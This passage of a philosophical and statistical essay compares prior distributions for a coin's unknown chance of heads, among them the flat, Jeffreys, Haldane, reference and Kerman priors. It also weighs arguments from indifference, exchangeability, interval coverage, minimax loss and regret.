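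Neither option is neutral in every respect. If all sequences of 20 tosses are equally probable, the probability of exactly ten heads is 0.176 and that of twenty heads is about one in a million. Someone who claims to know nothing about the coin would then be nearly certain that it won't land heads every time. If all counts of heads are equally probable, both results have a probability of 1/21. But 184,756 sequences contain ten heads and only one contains twenty, so the unbroken run is then 184,756 times as probable as any particular sequence with ten heads.

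A physical process could make either distribution correct. Suppose someone fills an urn with 20 balls, each black or white. Tossing a fair coin for the color of each ball makes all the sequences of colors equally probable, while choosing the number of black balls at random from 0 to 20 makes all the counts of black balls equally probable. A person who has no idea how the urn was filled is not justified in assuming either process.

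### Carnap's continuum and exchangeability

Carnap worked out both options in detail. One of his measures gives the same probability to every complete description of which individuals have which properties. For a coin, each such description is a sequence of outcomes. The other measure, m*, gives the same probability to every count and divides each count's probability equally among its sequences. Carnap at first recommended m*, which agrees with the flat prior when there are two outcomes, but as Huemer notes, he later withdrew his support for the resulting method.

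In 1952 Carnap placed both measures in a *continuum of inductive methods*, the family for which Lewis worked out the best prior size. For two outcomes these methods are the symmetric Beta priors, and Carnap's parameter λ is the prior size. The measure m* corresponds to λ = 2, and the measure that gives all sequences equal probability is the limit as λ goes to infinity.

| λ (prior size) | Probability of HH, and of TT | Probability of HT, and of TH | Credence in heads after one head |
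|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limiting case) | 0.500 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 (Jeffreys) | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.750 |
| 2 (flat) | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 20 | 0.262 | 0.238 | 0.524 |
| Infinite | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

Every row treats heads and tails alike and gives HT and TH the same probability. The rows differ in how strongly a person expects the tosses to resemble each other. Carnap's framework allowed any value of λ, and he treated the choice as partly practical.

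De Finetti identified exchangeability as the feature all these methods share. A person's credences are *exchangeable* if the probability they give to a sequence depends only on how many heads it contains, not on the order. Suppose a person with exchangeable credences gives probability w(k) to exactly k heads in n tosses. Zabell explains that their credences are then the same as if someone chose, with probability w(k), an urn containing k heads-tickets and n−k tails-tickets, and drew out all the tickets in random order. For an unlimited series of tosses, de Finetti proved that exchangeable credences are the same as if the coin had an unknown chance of heads and the person had a prior over it.

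Exchangeability is a reasonable form of indifference. Someone who sees no difference between the third toss and the seventh has no reason to treat HT and TH differently. But exchangeability doesn't determine the weights w(k). The flat prior makes them all equal, while the skeptic, who gives every sequence the same probability, makes them proportional to the number of sequences with k heads. De Finetti regarded the choice of weights as a matter of personal opinion, which the rules of probability don't settle.

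The finite version does strengthen Bayes's argument. In 1799 Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier considered an urn with a known number of tickets, an unknown number of them white. They gave every possible number of white tickets the same probability and drew tickets without replacement. They found that the credence that the next ticket is white follows the rule of succession, however many tickets the urn holds.

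Later writers were surprised that a finite urn gave the same rule as an unlimited series. According to Zabell, this happens because both processes are exchangeable and make every count equally probable, so they are the same process up to the size of the urn. For example, the rule of succession gives the sequence HTHH a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20. The probability of three heads in four tosses is 1/5, and dividing that equally among the four sequences with three heads also gives 1/20.

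Someone can therefore hold the flat prior's credences without mentioning an unknown chance, so they don't have to choose between p and p². This answers Fisher's objection more completely than the scholium did. But the defender of the flat prior still has to explain why we should assign equal probabilities to counts rather than to sequences.

### Does the chance come first?

Huemer proposes applying the principle of indifference to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation, which could answer both objections. In one of his examples, someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. The probability that the lamp is on is 1/2 if we treat "on" and "off" as equally probable, but 1/3 if we treat the three colors as equally probable. The second answer seems right because the color of the marble explains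 the state of the lamp.

Huemer handles a standard puzzle about speed in the same way. Sue's 100-mile drive takes between one and two hours. The probability that it takes less than an hour and a half is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over times, but 2/3 if we spread it evenly over speeds. Huemer chooses 2/3 because her speed determines how long the trip takes.

For a repeated process with two outcomes, Huemer argues that the chance of each outcome explains the results, so we should spread belief evenly over the possible values of that chance rather than over the possible sequences. This gives Beta(1,1) and the rule of succession. The proposal also supports a flat prior on the chance of one head rather than on the chance of two heads in a row, because the first chance explains the second. The same reasoning applies to the chance that a matching pair is two heads.

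Unlike an appeal to symmetry, this argument singles out the flat prior, but it relies on a disputed view of chance. On that view, laws of nature govern events, so the chances they determine can explain what happens. Followers of Hume, including Lewis, hold that laws only summarize the pattern of events, which makes the events more basic than the laws. Huemer accepts that, on this Humean view, his rule would assign equal probability to every sequence of events. He takes this as a reason to reject the view.

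A Humean could equally well take it as a reason to reject the rule, because it is strange for a bet on a coin to depend on a view about the nature of laws. If both sides followed the rule, two people who had watched a coin land heads ten times in a row would have credences of 0.917 and 0.5 in heads on the next toss, only because they disagreed about what laws are.

Huemer's rule also weakens Bayes's defense of the flat prior. In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, Smithson observes that sequences seem more basic than proportions, since individual results determine the total. If counts and sequences were the only options, the rule would favor the skeptic.

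A coin's chance of heads can itself be explained, for example by the coin's shape and the way someone tosses it. Suppose a dart is equally likely to hit any point of a round board one foot in radius, and someone has painted a central disc on the board with a compass set to an unknown radius. The chance of hitting the disc is the square of the radius in feet. The compass setting explains the chance, so by Huemer's rule belief should be spread evenly over the radius. The prior for the chance is then Beta(1/2,1), with a mean of 1/3. Someone who knew only that the dart had a fixed chance of hitting the disc would start from the flat prior, with a mean of 1/2.

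For cases of this kind, Huemer proposes applying the principle at the most basic level the person knows about, and revising the prior if they discover a deeper level. On this view, the flat prior is a provisional choice for someone who knows there is a fixed chance but nothing about what produces it.

Smithson questions whether such a person may assume that the chance is fixed. Huemer's reply needs only a small initial credence in a fixed chance. Suppose this credence is 1%, and the other 99% goes to a hypothesis on which past results are irrelevant and every toss has probability 1/2 of landing heads. Ten heads in a row have probability 1/11 if the chance is fixed but unknown, and 1/1,024 on the alternative. After ten heads, the credence in another head is 0.70. After twenty, it is 0.954, almost the same as under the rule of succession.

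Smithson answers that a careful skeptic would choose a different alternative, in which the coin has a fixed chance of heads up to the present toss and a chance of zero from then on. This hypothesis predicts the heads seen so far just as well as the hypothesis that the chance stays fixed. If the two start out equally probable, they stay equally probable after a run of heads, and after a long run the credence in another head settles near 1/2.

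That hypothesis is powerful only because the change comes just before the bettor bets. Someone who sets their credences before the first toss has to divide a limited amount of probability among all the times when the chance could drop to zero, so each late time can get only a tiny share. Their credence in another head therefore still approaches 1 as heads accumulate.

Smithson has a more general argument that avoids this reply. If a bettor spreads belief evenly over every way the chance could vary with time, the chance at earlier tosses carries no information about the chance at the next, and the bettor's credence stays at 1/2. To avoid this result, the bettor needs some reason to expect the chance to be stable. We have plenty of evidence that a coin's chance is stable, since coins don't usually change shape between tosses, but that evidence comes from experience, not from indifference.

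### Is ignorance a probability at all?

Norton accepts the principle of indifference and blames the paradoxes on representing complete ignorance by a probability distribution. He instead proposes a single degree of belief, "ignorance", for every claim that is neither certainly true nor certainly false. Someone completely ignorant about a coin would have this same degree of belief in "the chance of heads is below 1/2", "the chance is below 1/4" and "the next two tosses will both land heads".

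One of his arguments concerns negation. Suppose a coded message is about to arrive, and a certain code number means "sea" in one codebook and "not sea" in another. Someone who knows nothing about the message should have the same attitude to that number whichever codebook is in use. They should therefore believe "sea" and "not sea" to the same degree, and likewise for any other claim and its negation.

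Norton adds only that if a claim A entails a claim B, then B has at least as much support as A. Since "not B" entails "not A", "not A" also has at least as much support as "not B". But each claim has the same support as its negation, so A has at least as much support as B, and the two are equal. With a few more steps, Norton shows that all uncertain claims have the same degree of support. Probabilities can't behave like this, because the three possible counts in two tosses can't each have the same probability as their negations.

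By this standard, someone with a flat prior has substantial opinions about the chance. They are 90% sure that it lies between 0.05 and 0.95, and regard 20 to 1 as fair odds against exactly ten heads in 20 tosses. Norton thinks such a distribution could at best represent partial ignorance.

The main drawback of his alternative is that it offers no way to learn from evidence. Norton acknowledges that a state of complete ignorance resists Bayesian updating, so seeing seven heads in ten tosses would not produce a credence of 0.667 or any other value. A bettor who must name a price needs some other way to choose one. Some philosophers keep the rules of probability but represent ignorance by a set of priors instead of a single prior.

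Huemer makes a related argument against anyone who refuses to assign probabilities without evidence. By the usual definition, the conditional probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the evidence. If those two probabilities don't exist beforehand, no amount of evidence can produce the conditional probability. He adds that having no reason to believe any of several claims is a way of having equal reason to believe each. The argument is strong against someone who wants probabilities only after the data arrive, but weaker against Norton, who doesn't claim that ignorance must turn into a probability in the usual way.

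A more direct reply is that the bettor in the coin problem is not completely ignorant, because they know that the coin has two outcomes and a fixed chance of heads. Norton himself allows equal probabilities when a person knows enough to identify the right set of alternatives. The bettor knows enough to reject equal probabilities for sequences, since those amount to certainty that the coin is fair. They also know enough to justify a credence of 1/2 on the first toss if nothing distinguishes heads from tails.

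Treating heads and tails alike, and every toss alike, doesn't determine how far a single head should raise the bettor's credence in heads above 1/2. To get exactly 2/3, the bettor must also assume either, with Bayes, that all numbers of heads are equally probable or, with Huemer, that the chance is the basic quantity. Both assumptions are reasonable, but a bettor who rejects them and starts from Beta(2,2) or the Jeffreys prior still doesn't favor heads over tails, or one toss over another.

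## Which other priors claim to be neutral?

Statisticians have also derived default priors from formal rules, hoping to exclude personal opinion. The best-known rules give symmetric Beta priors with both parameters below 1. Compared with the flat prior, these priors put more probability near 0 and 1, and early tosses change credences more.

### Jeffreys: the same beliefs on every scale

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, wanted a rule that gives the same beliefs whether someone applies it to p, p² or any other description of the coin. His rule uses the *Fisher information*, which measures how well data distinguish a chance from others very close to it.

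For one toss, let x be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The logarithm of the likelihood is x ln p + (1−x) ln(1−p), and its slope with respect to p is (x−p)/[p(1−p)]. The Fisher information is the variance of this slope when p is the true chance. Since x has variance p(1−p),

I(p) = p(1−p)/[p(1−p)]² = 1/[p(1−p)]

Jeffreys's rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the information. This gives p^(−1/2) (1−p)^(−1/2), which is Beta(1/2,1/2).

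The square root makes the rule invariant. Describing the coin by r instead of p multiplies the slope by dp/dr and the information by (dp/dr)². The square root of the information is therefore multiplied by |dp/dr|, just as a probability density is, so applying the rule directly to r gives the same beliefs as applying it to p and converting to r. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) calls the lack of this property the worst drawback of a uniform prior.

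Invariance doesn't make the Jeffreys prior neutral. As *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) notes, the prior is flat over arcsin(2p−1). On that scale, the distance from p = 0 to p = 0.01 is about the same as the distance from p = 0.5 to p = 0.6, so each range gets a probability of 6.4%. A prior that is flat over p gives them 1% and 10%.

A more serious objection is that the Fisher information depends on the experiment as well as the coin. Suppose someone plans to toss until they have seen k heads. They need k/p tosses on average, so the information is k/[p²(1−p)], and the rule now gives a density proportional to p^(−1) (1−p)^(−1/2). This is the limiting case Beta(0,1/2), which gives a credence of h/(n+1/2) after h heads in n tosses.

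Suppose two people choose their priors by Jeffreys' rule and watch the same coin land tails four times and then heads. One had planned to watch five tosses and now has a credence of 0.25 in heads on the next toss. The other had planned to stop at the first head and has a credence of 0.182. The tosses give them the same evidence about p, the chance of heads, because the likelihood is proportional to p(1−p)⁴ in both cases. Their plans are not evidence about the coin, yet the rule gives them different priors because of those plans, so they would pay different prices for a bet on the next toss. Someone who has no plan for when to stop can't apply the rule.

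In *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, Kass and Wasserman (1996) describe how Jeffreys moved from treating such priors as unique representations of ignorance towards treating them as conventions. A convention for reporting results can reasonably depend on a study's design, but it is harder to see why a credence used for betting should.

### Haldane: flat log odds

The Haldane prior, Beta(0,0), is named after the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. In 1968 Jaynes derived it from a thought experiment about a large population whose members have conflicting information and therefore different credences in success. Everyone then receives the same new piece of evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. This multiplies each person's odds of success by a common factor a, so a credence θ becomes

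θ′ = aθ/(1 − θ + aθ)

On the log-odds scale, ln[θ/(1−θ)], everyone moves by the same distance, ln a. Jaynes defines complete ignorance as a spread of opinions that no such shift would change. Only an even spread over the log odds qualifies, and its density over θ is proportional to 1/[θ(1−θ)]. Jaynes adopts this spread as a single statistician's prior over the unknown chance. *A Noninformative Prior on a Space of Distribution Functions* (2017) extends his argument to any finite number of outcomes.

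The final step is questionable, because evidence shifts people's credences but not a coin's chance. Still, the result is attractive because the credence after h heads in n tosses is h/n, which Jaynes thought more natural than the rule of succession.

The Haldane prior is defective from the first toss. The area under its density is infinite, so it doesn't define a credence in heads before any data. Under a Beta(0.001,0.001) prior, a single head raises the credence in another to 0.999, and that credence approaches 1 as the parameters shrink to zero. After one head, a Kelly bettor who followed the Haldane prior would stake everything on a second.

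Jaynes saw this as a merit in some cases. A chemist who sees one small sample of an unlabeled compound dissolve in water infers at once that all samples will. Jaynes thought the Haldane prior suited someone who isn't sure that both outcomes are possible. One success and one failure turn it into Beta(1,1), so he recommended the flat prior to anyone who knows that both can happen, as we do with an ordinary coin.

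But knowing that both outcomes can happen tells you less than seeing each one once. Knowing they can happen rules out chances of exactly 0 and 1, while seeing one of each also makes chances near 1/2 more probable than those near 0 or 1. For example, someone who knows that lottery tickets sometimes win has learned much less than someone who bought two and won with one.

### Reference priors: learning as much as possible

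José Bernardo proposed another rule in 1979, which he later developed with James Berger and Dongchu Sun. A *reference prior* is the prior whose holder expects to learn the most from the data. The amount learned is the average logarithm of the ratio between the updated density and the prior density, with the average taken over the updated distribution. For a long series of n tosses, its expected value is approximately

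½ ln(n/2πe) + ln π − D

D measures how far the chosen prior is from the Jeffreys prior and is zero only when they are the same, so the Jeffreys prior maximizes the expression. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* notes that the Jeffreys and reference rules agree in problems with one unknown quantity, so for a coin the reference prior also depends on the stopping rule.

The flat prior comes close to this maximum. Its D is ln π − 1, or about 0.14, which is 0.21 bits. Someone with the Jeffreys prior expects to learn about 2.9 bits from a hundred tosses, and someone with the flat prior about 2.7.

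The formula holds only for a large number of tosses. For a single toss, the prior that maximizes expected learning gives probability 1/2 to a coin that always lands heads and 1/2 to one that always lands tails. Someone with this prior expects to learn one bit from the toss, compared with 0.28 bits for someone with the flat prior, but the prior is clearly not uninformative. The choice of prior matters most for early bets, where the justification from long series is weakest. Kass and Wasserman similarly think it dangerous to trust any default prior chosen by a formal rule when samples are small, but they find Jeffreys's rules reasonable when samples are large.

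### Kerman: half above and half below

Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, calls a prior *neutral* if, after updating on the data, the unknown chance is about equally likely to be above or below the observed frequency.

His derivation relies on an approximation for the median of Beta(a,b), (a−1/3)/(a+b−2/3). Starting from a symmetric prior Beta(a,a), the median after h successes in n trials is about

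(h + a − 1/3)/(n + 2a − 2/3)

Setting a = 1/3 reduces this to h/n, so Kerman recommends Beta(1/3,1/3). After one success in 40 trials, the probability that the true chance exceeds 1/40 is 0.508 under his prior, 0.373 under Haldane, 0.570 under Jeffreys and 0.726 under the flat prior. More trials don't remove the imbalance if successes stay rare. After one success in n trials, the probability under the flat prior that the true chance exceeds 1/n rises from 0.593 at n = 3 towards 0.736 as n grows.

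Kerman's prior appeals to someone who wants to report results without seeming to push them up or down. But this neutrality fails if every trial has the same outcome. A bettor also needs the mean rather than the median, and the mean, (h+1/3)/(n+2/3), is still pulled towards 1/2. Treating the observed frequency as the neutral point is also a choice, and a Bayesian who regards that frequency as a noisy estimate need not make it.

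The prior is itself strongly weighted toward extreme chances. Kerman calculates that it gives a 21.3% probability to log odds beyond 5 in either direction, meaning a chance below 0.7% or above 99.3%. The flat prior gives such chances a probability of 1.3%.

### The case for the flat prior as the consensus

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen argued in 2009 that statisticians should adopt the flat prior as their consensus prior. They looked at what a prior predicts about the data, which revives Bayes's argument from counts. The predictions for ten coin tosses, made before any toss, show how much the competing priors differ.

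| Prior | No heads | Five heads | All ten tosses alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.182 |
| Jeffreys | 0.176 | 0.061 | 0.352 |
| Beta(1/3,1/3) | 0.235 | 0.046 | 0.469 |
| Haldane (limit) | 0.500 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

Under Kerman's prior, the probability that all ten tosses land the same way is nearly one half. Under the Jeffreys prior, getting no heads is nearly three times as probable as getting five. Only the flat prior makes all eleven possible counts of heads equally probable.

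Jeffreys's own work gives the argument some support. Tuyl (2016), in *On the multinomial, priors and zero counts*, points out that Jeffreys derived the uniform prior as the default in 1939, starting from a finite population. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) describes the same derivation, which makes all counts in the population equally probable, as Prevost and L'Huilier did for their urn. Jeffreys then suggested giving extra probability to populations in which all members are alike.

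In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, Tuyl (2017) defends the uniform prior for trials with more than two outcomes as well. He finds that newer objective priors do badly when some outcomes have not occurred. Kalina likewise recommends keeping both Beta parameters at 1 or above, because smaller values can put the peak of the updated density at 0 or 1 when counts are very small.

Kerman objects that the true rates in clinical trials are unlikely to be spread evenly between 0 and 1, since many events of interest are rare. That may well be right, but it is information about clinical trials, and it supports an informed prior for rare events better than it supports a symmetric prior, which treats very high rates as no less probable than very low ones. The consensus argument has the same weakness as the scholium, because it relies on equal probabilities for counts rather than for sequences.

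### Estimates and intervals side by side

The next table shows what each prior gives after one success in five trials and after ten in fifty. The observed frequency is 0.2 in both cases. The intervals leave out 2.5% of the updated probability at each end.

| Prior | Credence, 1 in 5 | 95% interval | Credence, 10 in 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haldane | 0.200 | 0.006 to 0.602 | 0.200 | 0.102 to 0.320 |
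| Beta(1/3,1/3) | 0.235 | 0.016 to 0.622 | 0.204 | 0.106 to 0.324 |
| Jeffreys and reference | 0.250 | 0.023 to 0.629 | 0.206 | 0.108 to 0.326 |
| Beta(1,1) | 0.286 | 0.043 to 0.641 | 0.212 | 0.113 to 0.331 |

With five trials, the credences differ by up to 0.086, and the lower end of the flat prior's interval is about seven times that of Haldane's. With fifty trials, the credences differ by at most 0.012, and the intervals are nearly the same.

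Many statisticians prefer to judge such intervals by their *coverage*, which is how often they contain the true chance over repeated series of tosses. The usual textbook interval, the observed frequency plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, should have 95% coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that it can fall well short. When the chance is 0.005, its coverage is 94.5% with 591 trials and 79.2% with 592. For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Jeffreys interval or one that Edwin Wilson introduced in 1927.

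Coverage varies with the true chance because n tosses can produce only n+1 different intervals. The following figures are for ten tosses. The figures for the Jeffreys prior use the limits that Brown and colleagues list, with a lower limit of zero when there are no successes.

| True chance | Coverage, flat prior | Coverage, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 82% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 91% | 99% |
| 0.10 | 93% | 99% |
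| 0.20 | 97% | 97% |
| 0.22 | 95% | 87% |
| 0.30 | 92% | 92% |
| 0.40 | 98% | 94% |
| 0.50 | 98% | 98% |

The Jeffreys interval is much more reliable here for chances of 0.1 or less, but its coverage dips sharply just above 0.217, where the interval for no successes ends. Brown and colleagues remove the dip by extending that interval, to 0.31 for ten tosses. Kerman reports that near 0 and 1, coverage can fall to about 80% for the flat prior and 85% for the Jeffreys prior and his own. Without adjusted limits, coverage for all three drops to zero extremely close to 0 and 1.

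Brown and colleagues also find that the Jeffreys interval's average coverage is very close to 95%, even in small samples. But their average gives every chance equal weight, and with those weights the flat prior's intervals average exactly 95%, so the average is no reason to prefer Jeffreys. The better reason to prefer it is its coverage at small chances, which matters to people who study defects or side effects.

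Later work generally supports the Jeffreys interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, support their earlier recommendations with large-sample calculations. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, combines two unknown proportions to estimate what share of the relevant documents a search has found. His intervals are most accurate when both prior parameters are 0.5, and less accurate with uniform priors. But his problem differs from estimating a coin's chance of heads, and an interval's good coverage doesn't show that the credence at its center is the best price for the next bet.

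### When the disagreement stops mattering

None of these priors is "uninformative" in the sense of contributing nothing to the conclusion. Kalina calls the term misleading because neither the flat nor the Jeffreys prior reproduces the observed frequency. Haldane's prior does, but it therefore allows certainty after one toss. Kerman himself regards "noninformative" as a matter of convention and describes all such priors as weakly informative. That description is defensible, since each prior counts for at most two imaginary trials. It is also defensible to call each prior neutral in one particular respect. But neutrality over counts, over scales of measurement and around the observed frequency are different properties, and no Beta prior has all three.

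How long the choice matters depends on how rare the less common outcome is, as well as on the number of trials. The flat and Haldane credences, which are the furthest apart, differ by

|1 − 2h/n|/(n+2)

It is natural to compare the gap with the standard error of the observed frequency f = h/n, which is √[f(1−f)/n]. If f is 0.2, the gap falls below a quarter of the standard error after about 32 trials (roughly 6 successes). If f is 0.1, it takes about 110 trials (roughly 11 successes), and if f is 0.01, about 1,550 (roughly 16 successes). For rare events, the number of successes is therefore a safer guide than the number of trials. If f is 0.4 or more, the gap is below a quarter of the standard error at any sample size.

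The flat and Jeffreys priors are closer to each other. In the ticket market, people who hold them would act differently at 3.6% of prices after one success in five trials, and at about 0.6% after ten successes in fifty.

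## Is the flat prior the safest against the worst case?

Someone who finds none of these derivations convincing could still choose the flat prior for safety, because it may never lead them far wrong, whatever the coin's chance of heads. Statisticians make this idea precise with the *minimax* criterion. A rule is minimax if its largest expected loss, over all the chances the coin might have, is as small as any rule can make it. Whether the flat prior gives a minimax rule depends on how the loss is measured and how many tosses there will be.

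### Equal error at every chance

For a symmetric prior the mean is 1/2, and (1/2−p)² equals 1/4 − p(1−p). The mean squared error after n tosses is then

[s²/4 + (n−s²)·p(1−p)] / (n+s)²

Lecture notes from Duke University derive a Beta prior that gives the same error whatever the chance p is. p drops out of the error formula when s² = n, which gives the prior Beta(√n/2, √n/2) and an error of 1/[4(√n+1)²].

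Notes from Lund University include a short proof that such a prior is minimax. If another estimate had a smaller worst-case error, its error would be below the constant at every chance, so its average error under Beta(√n/2, √n/2) would also be lower. But no estimate has a lower average error under a prior than that prior's updated mean, so no such estimate exists.

| Planned tosses | Minimax prior | Its error at every chance | Flat prior, chance 0.5 | Flat prior, chance 0 or 1 | Flat prior does better |
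|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Beta(1,1) | 0.0278 | 0.0278 | 0.0278 | Same prior |
| 9 | Beta(1.5,1.5) | 0.0156 | 0.0186 | 0.0083 | Below 0.23 or above 0.77 |
| 100 | Beta(5,5) | 0.0021 | 0.0024 | 0.0001 | Below 0.31 or above 0.69 |

The flat prior is minimax only for someone who plans exactly four tosses. With nine, its worst-case error is 19% above the lowest achievable, but its error is about half the minimax prior's when the coin always lands the same way. With a hundred, the minimax prior is Beta(5,5), and the flat prior has the smaller error over 62% of the range of chances. Beta(5,5) does only slightly better on nearly fair coins, and that gain doesn't justify its larger errors on heavily biased ones. After a hundred tails in a row, for example, it still gives heads a credence of 0.045, compared with 0.0098 under the flat prior.

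A prior that depends on the planned number of tosses is also an odd state of belief because, as with Jeffreys's rule, a person's plans affect their credences. After one head, someone who planned nine tosses has a credence of 0.625 in heads on the next toss, and someone who planned a hundred has 0.545. If the first person unexpectedly gets 91 more tosses, they will wish they had started from a different prior, although they have learned nothing that counts against the old one. Beta(√n/2, √n/2) makes more sense as a way to make a single estimate at the end of an experiment than as an opinion about a coin.

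The answer also changes if errors about very biased coins count for more. Dividing the squared error by p(1−p) gives the observed frequency the same expected loss, 1/n, for every chance p, and makes it minimax.

### The safest prior for a series of bets

In the ticket market, a bettor who bets on every toss cares about the total of the squared errors, including the error before the first toss. The same proof applies to this total, so a prior that makes the total equal at every chance is minimax. For N bets, that prior's size s must make the sum of (n−s²)/(n+s)² over n = 0, 1, …, N−1 equal to zero.

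| Bets | Minimax prior | Its total loss | Worst total loss, flat prior | Worst total loss, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(0.44,0.44) | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| 65 | Beta(1,1) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| 100 | Beta(1.14,1.14) | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | Beta(2,2) | 1.13 | 1.30 | 1.46 |

In a short series, the worst coin for a cautious bettor is one that always lands the same way. Any symmetric prior starts with a credence of 1/2 and loses 0.25 on the first bet against such a coin, so the bettor can only limit later losses by learning quickly. In a long series, the noise from a nearly fair coin adds up, and a larger prior helps reduce it. The flat prior balances these two risks almost exactly at 65 bets, and its worst-case loss is still close to the minimum at a hundred.

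This result supports the flat prior more strongly than the estimation problem does. A bettor who doesn't know how long the game will last, but expects between a few dozen and a few hundred bets, can hardly do better against the worst case than to use the flat prior. But this depends on ticket prices being evenly spread.

### Regret and the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule

A forecaster's *regret* under the log loss is their total loss minus the total loss from using the best fixed chance in hindsight, which is the observed frequency h/n. Unlike an expected loss, regret is defined for every individual record, so it requires no assumption about how the coin behaves. For a Kelly bettor, each bit of regret halves their final money relative to what the best fixed strategy would have produced.

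The flat prior gives any sequence with h heads in n tosses a probability of 1/[(n+1)·C(n,h)], where C(n,h) is the number of sequences with that many heads. A fixed chance makes all of these sequences equally likely, so it can't give each one a probability above 1/C(n,h) without their total exceeding 1. The flat prior's regret is therefore at most log₂(n+1) bits, and it reaches this limit when every toss lands the same way.

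The Jeffreys prior gives the credence (h+1/2)/(n+1). Information theorists call this the *Krichevsky–Trofimov rule*, after two researchers who studied it in 1981 for data compression.

| Record of 100 tosses | Regret, flat prior | Regret, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 6.7 bits | 4.1 bits |
| 90 heads | 3.7 bits | 3.7 bits |
| 50 heads | 3.0 bits | 3.7 bits |

If a hundred tosses all come up heads, a Kelly bettor with the flat prior ends with 1/101 of the wealth of the best fixed strategy in hindsight, and one with the Jeffreys prior ends with about 1/18. If fifty of the hundred are heads, the fractions are about 1/8 and 1/13. The flat prior leaves the bettor closer to the best fixed strategy for any count from 12 to 88 heads, but its worst case, all heads or all tails, is much worse.

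The gap widens with more tosses. The flat prior's worst regret grows like log₂ n, and the Jeffreys prior's grows half as fast. After 10,000 tosses, the worst regret is 13.3 bits for the flat prior and 7.5 bits for the Jeffreys prior.

Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron proved a related result about expected losses in 1994. They compared a forecaster with someone who knows the true chance, considering only chances at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. In that range, the Jeffreys prior is minimax in the limit of many tosses. Its expected shortfall is about the same at every chance and matches the amount a forecaster using it expects to learn from the tosses, which is 2.9 bits for a hundred tosses.

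The restriction matters because the shortfall under the Jeffreys prior is 4.1 bits instead of 2.9 if the coin always lands heads, and the difference does not disappear with more tosses. Qun Xie and Barron showed in 1997 that adding a little prior probability very close to 0 and 1 removes this excess in the limit. In 2000 they proved a similar result for regret on individual sequences, where the smallest possible worst case is about ½ log₂(πn/2). Regret under the Jeffreys prior exceeds this by half a bit when all the tosses land the same way, and a slight modification again fixes this.

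To guard against the worst case for squared error after many tosses, a prior should be more concentrated around 1/2 than the flat one, because nearly fair coins give the noisiest results. For log loss, it should instead put more probability near 0 and 1 than the flat prior does, because the worst case is an extreme coin. Log loss heavily penalizes a forecaster who keeps giving some probability to an outcome that never happens, compared with one who gives it none.

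### Williamson: guarding against the largest loss

Philosophers have used similar reasoning to defend the principle of indifference. Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, considers someone who doesn't know which decisions they will face. He assumes that they should expect no loss from fully believing a truth, and more loss the less they believe it. He also assumes that the loss on a proposition should depend only on how strongly they believe it, and that losses on independent matters should add up. Only a logarithmic loss meets these conditions.

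Williamson then asks which beliefs minimize the worst expected loss over all the chances the evidence allows. For one toss of an unknown coin, the worst case is a coin that always lands on the side the person thought less likely. A credence of 1/2 keeps the expected loss at one bit whatever the coin's chance of heads, and any other credence risks a higher expected loss. He concludes that, in general, if equal belief in all the basic possibilities is compatible with the evidence, people should adopt it.

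The argument gives a credence of 1/2 in heads, but not the flat prior. Williamson restricts it to finitely many basic possibilities and sets aside propositions about chances, so it yields no prior over chances. If the basic possibilities are sequences of tosses, it assigns equal probabilities to the sequences, which are the credences of someone certain that the coin is fair.

For ten tosses, equal probabilities guarantee a loss of ten bits. The flat prior loses 11.4 bits if five tosses land heads and 3.5 if all ten do. Its largest loss is therefore greater than that of equal probabilities, although it does far better when the coin is strongly biased. Williamson's criterion depends only on the largest loss, whereas regret is the loss minus what a better-informed person would have lost on the same record. After ten heads, the regret is ten bits for equal probabilities and 3.5 for the flat prior.

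The ticket market has the same feature. Someone who always uses a credence of 1/2 earns 25 on average over a hundred bets, whatever the coin. Someone with the flat prior earns 24.3 on average if the coin is fair and 40.3 if its chance of heads is 0.9. A bettor who wants the highest guaranteed average profit should therefore keep a credence of 1/2 and ignore the results, giving up about 15 when the chance is 0.9 to avoid earning 0.7 less when the coin is fair. I think this is a reason to judge a bettor's safety by regret rather than by guaranteed profit.

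Williamson's own method does learn from data. Instead of ordinary updating, he uses the rule that Radzvilas and colleagues tested, which picks the credence closest to 1/2 within a confidence interval. With Wilson's 95% interval, seven heads in ten tosses give a range of 0.40 to 0.89, so the credence stays at 0.5. Seventy heads in a hundred give 0.60 to 0.78, so the credence moves to 0.60. The flat prior gives 0.667 in the first case and 0.696 in the second. No Beta prior can stay at exactly 1/2 and then move in this way.

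### Pettigrew: guarding against inaccuracy

Pettigrew's *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference* defends equal credences on grounds of accuracy instead of practical losses. It argues that someone with no evidence should minimize their worst-case inaccuracy. Williamson summarizes the derivation in two steps. First, renaming the possibilities should not change the measure of inaccuracy, so equal credences are equally inaccurate whichever possibility is true. Second, any other credences are more inaccurate than equal credences in at least one possibility, so their worst case is worse. This reasoning closely resembles the proof that a constant error is minimax.

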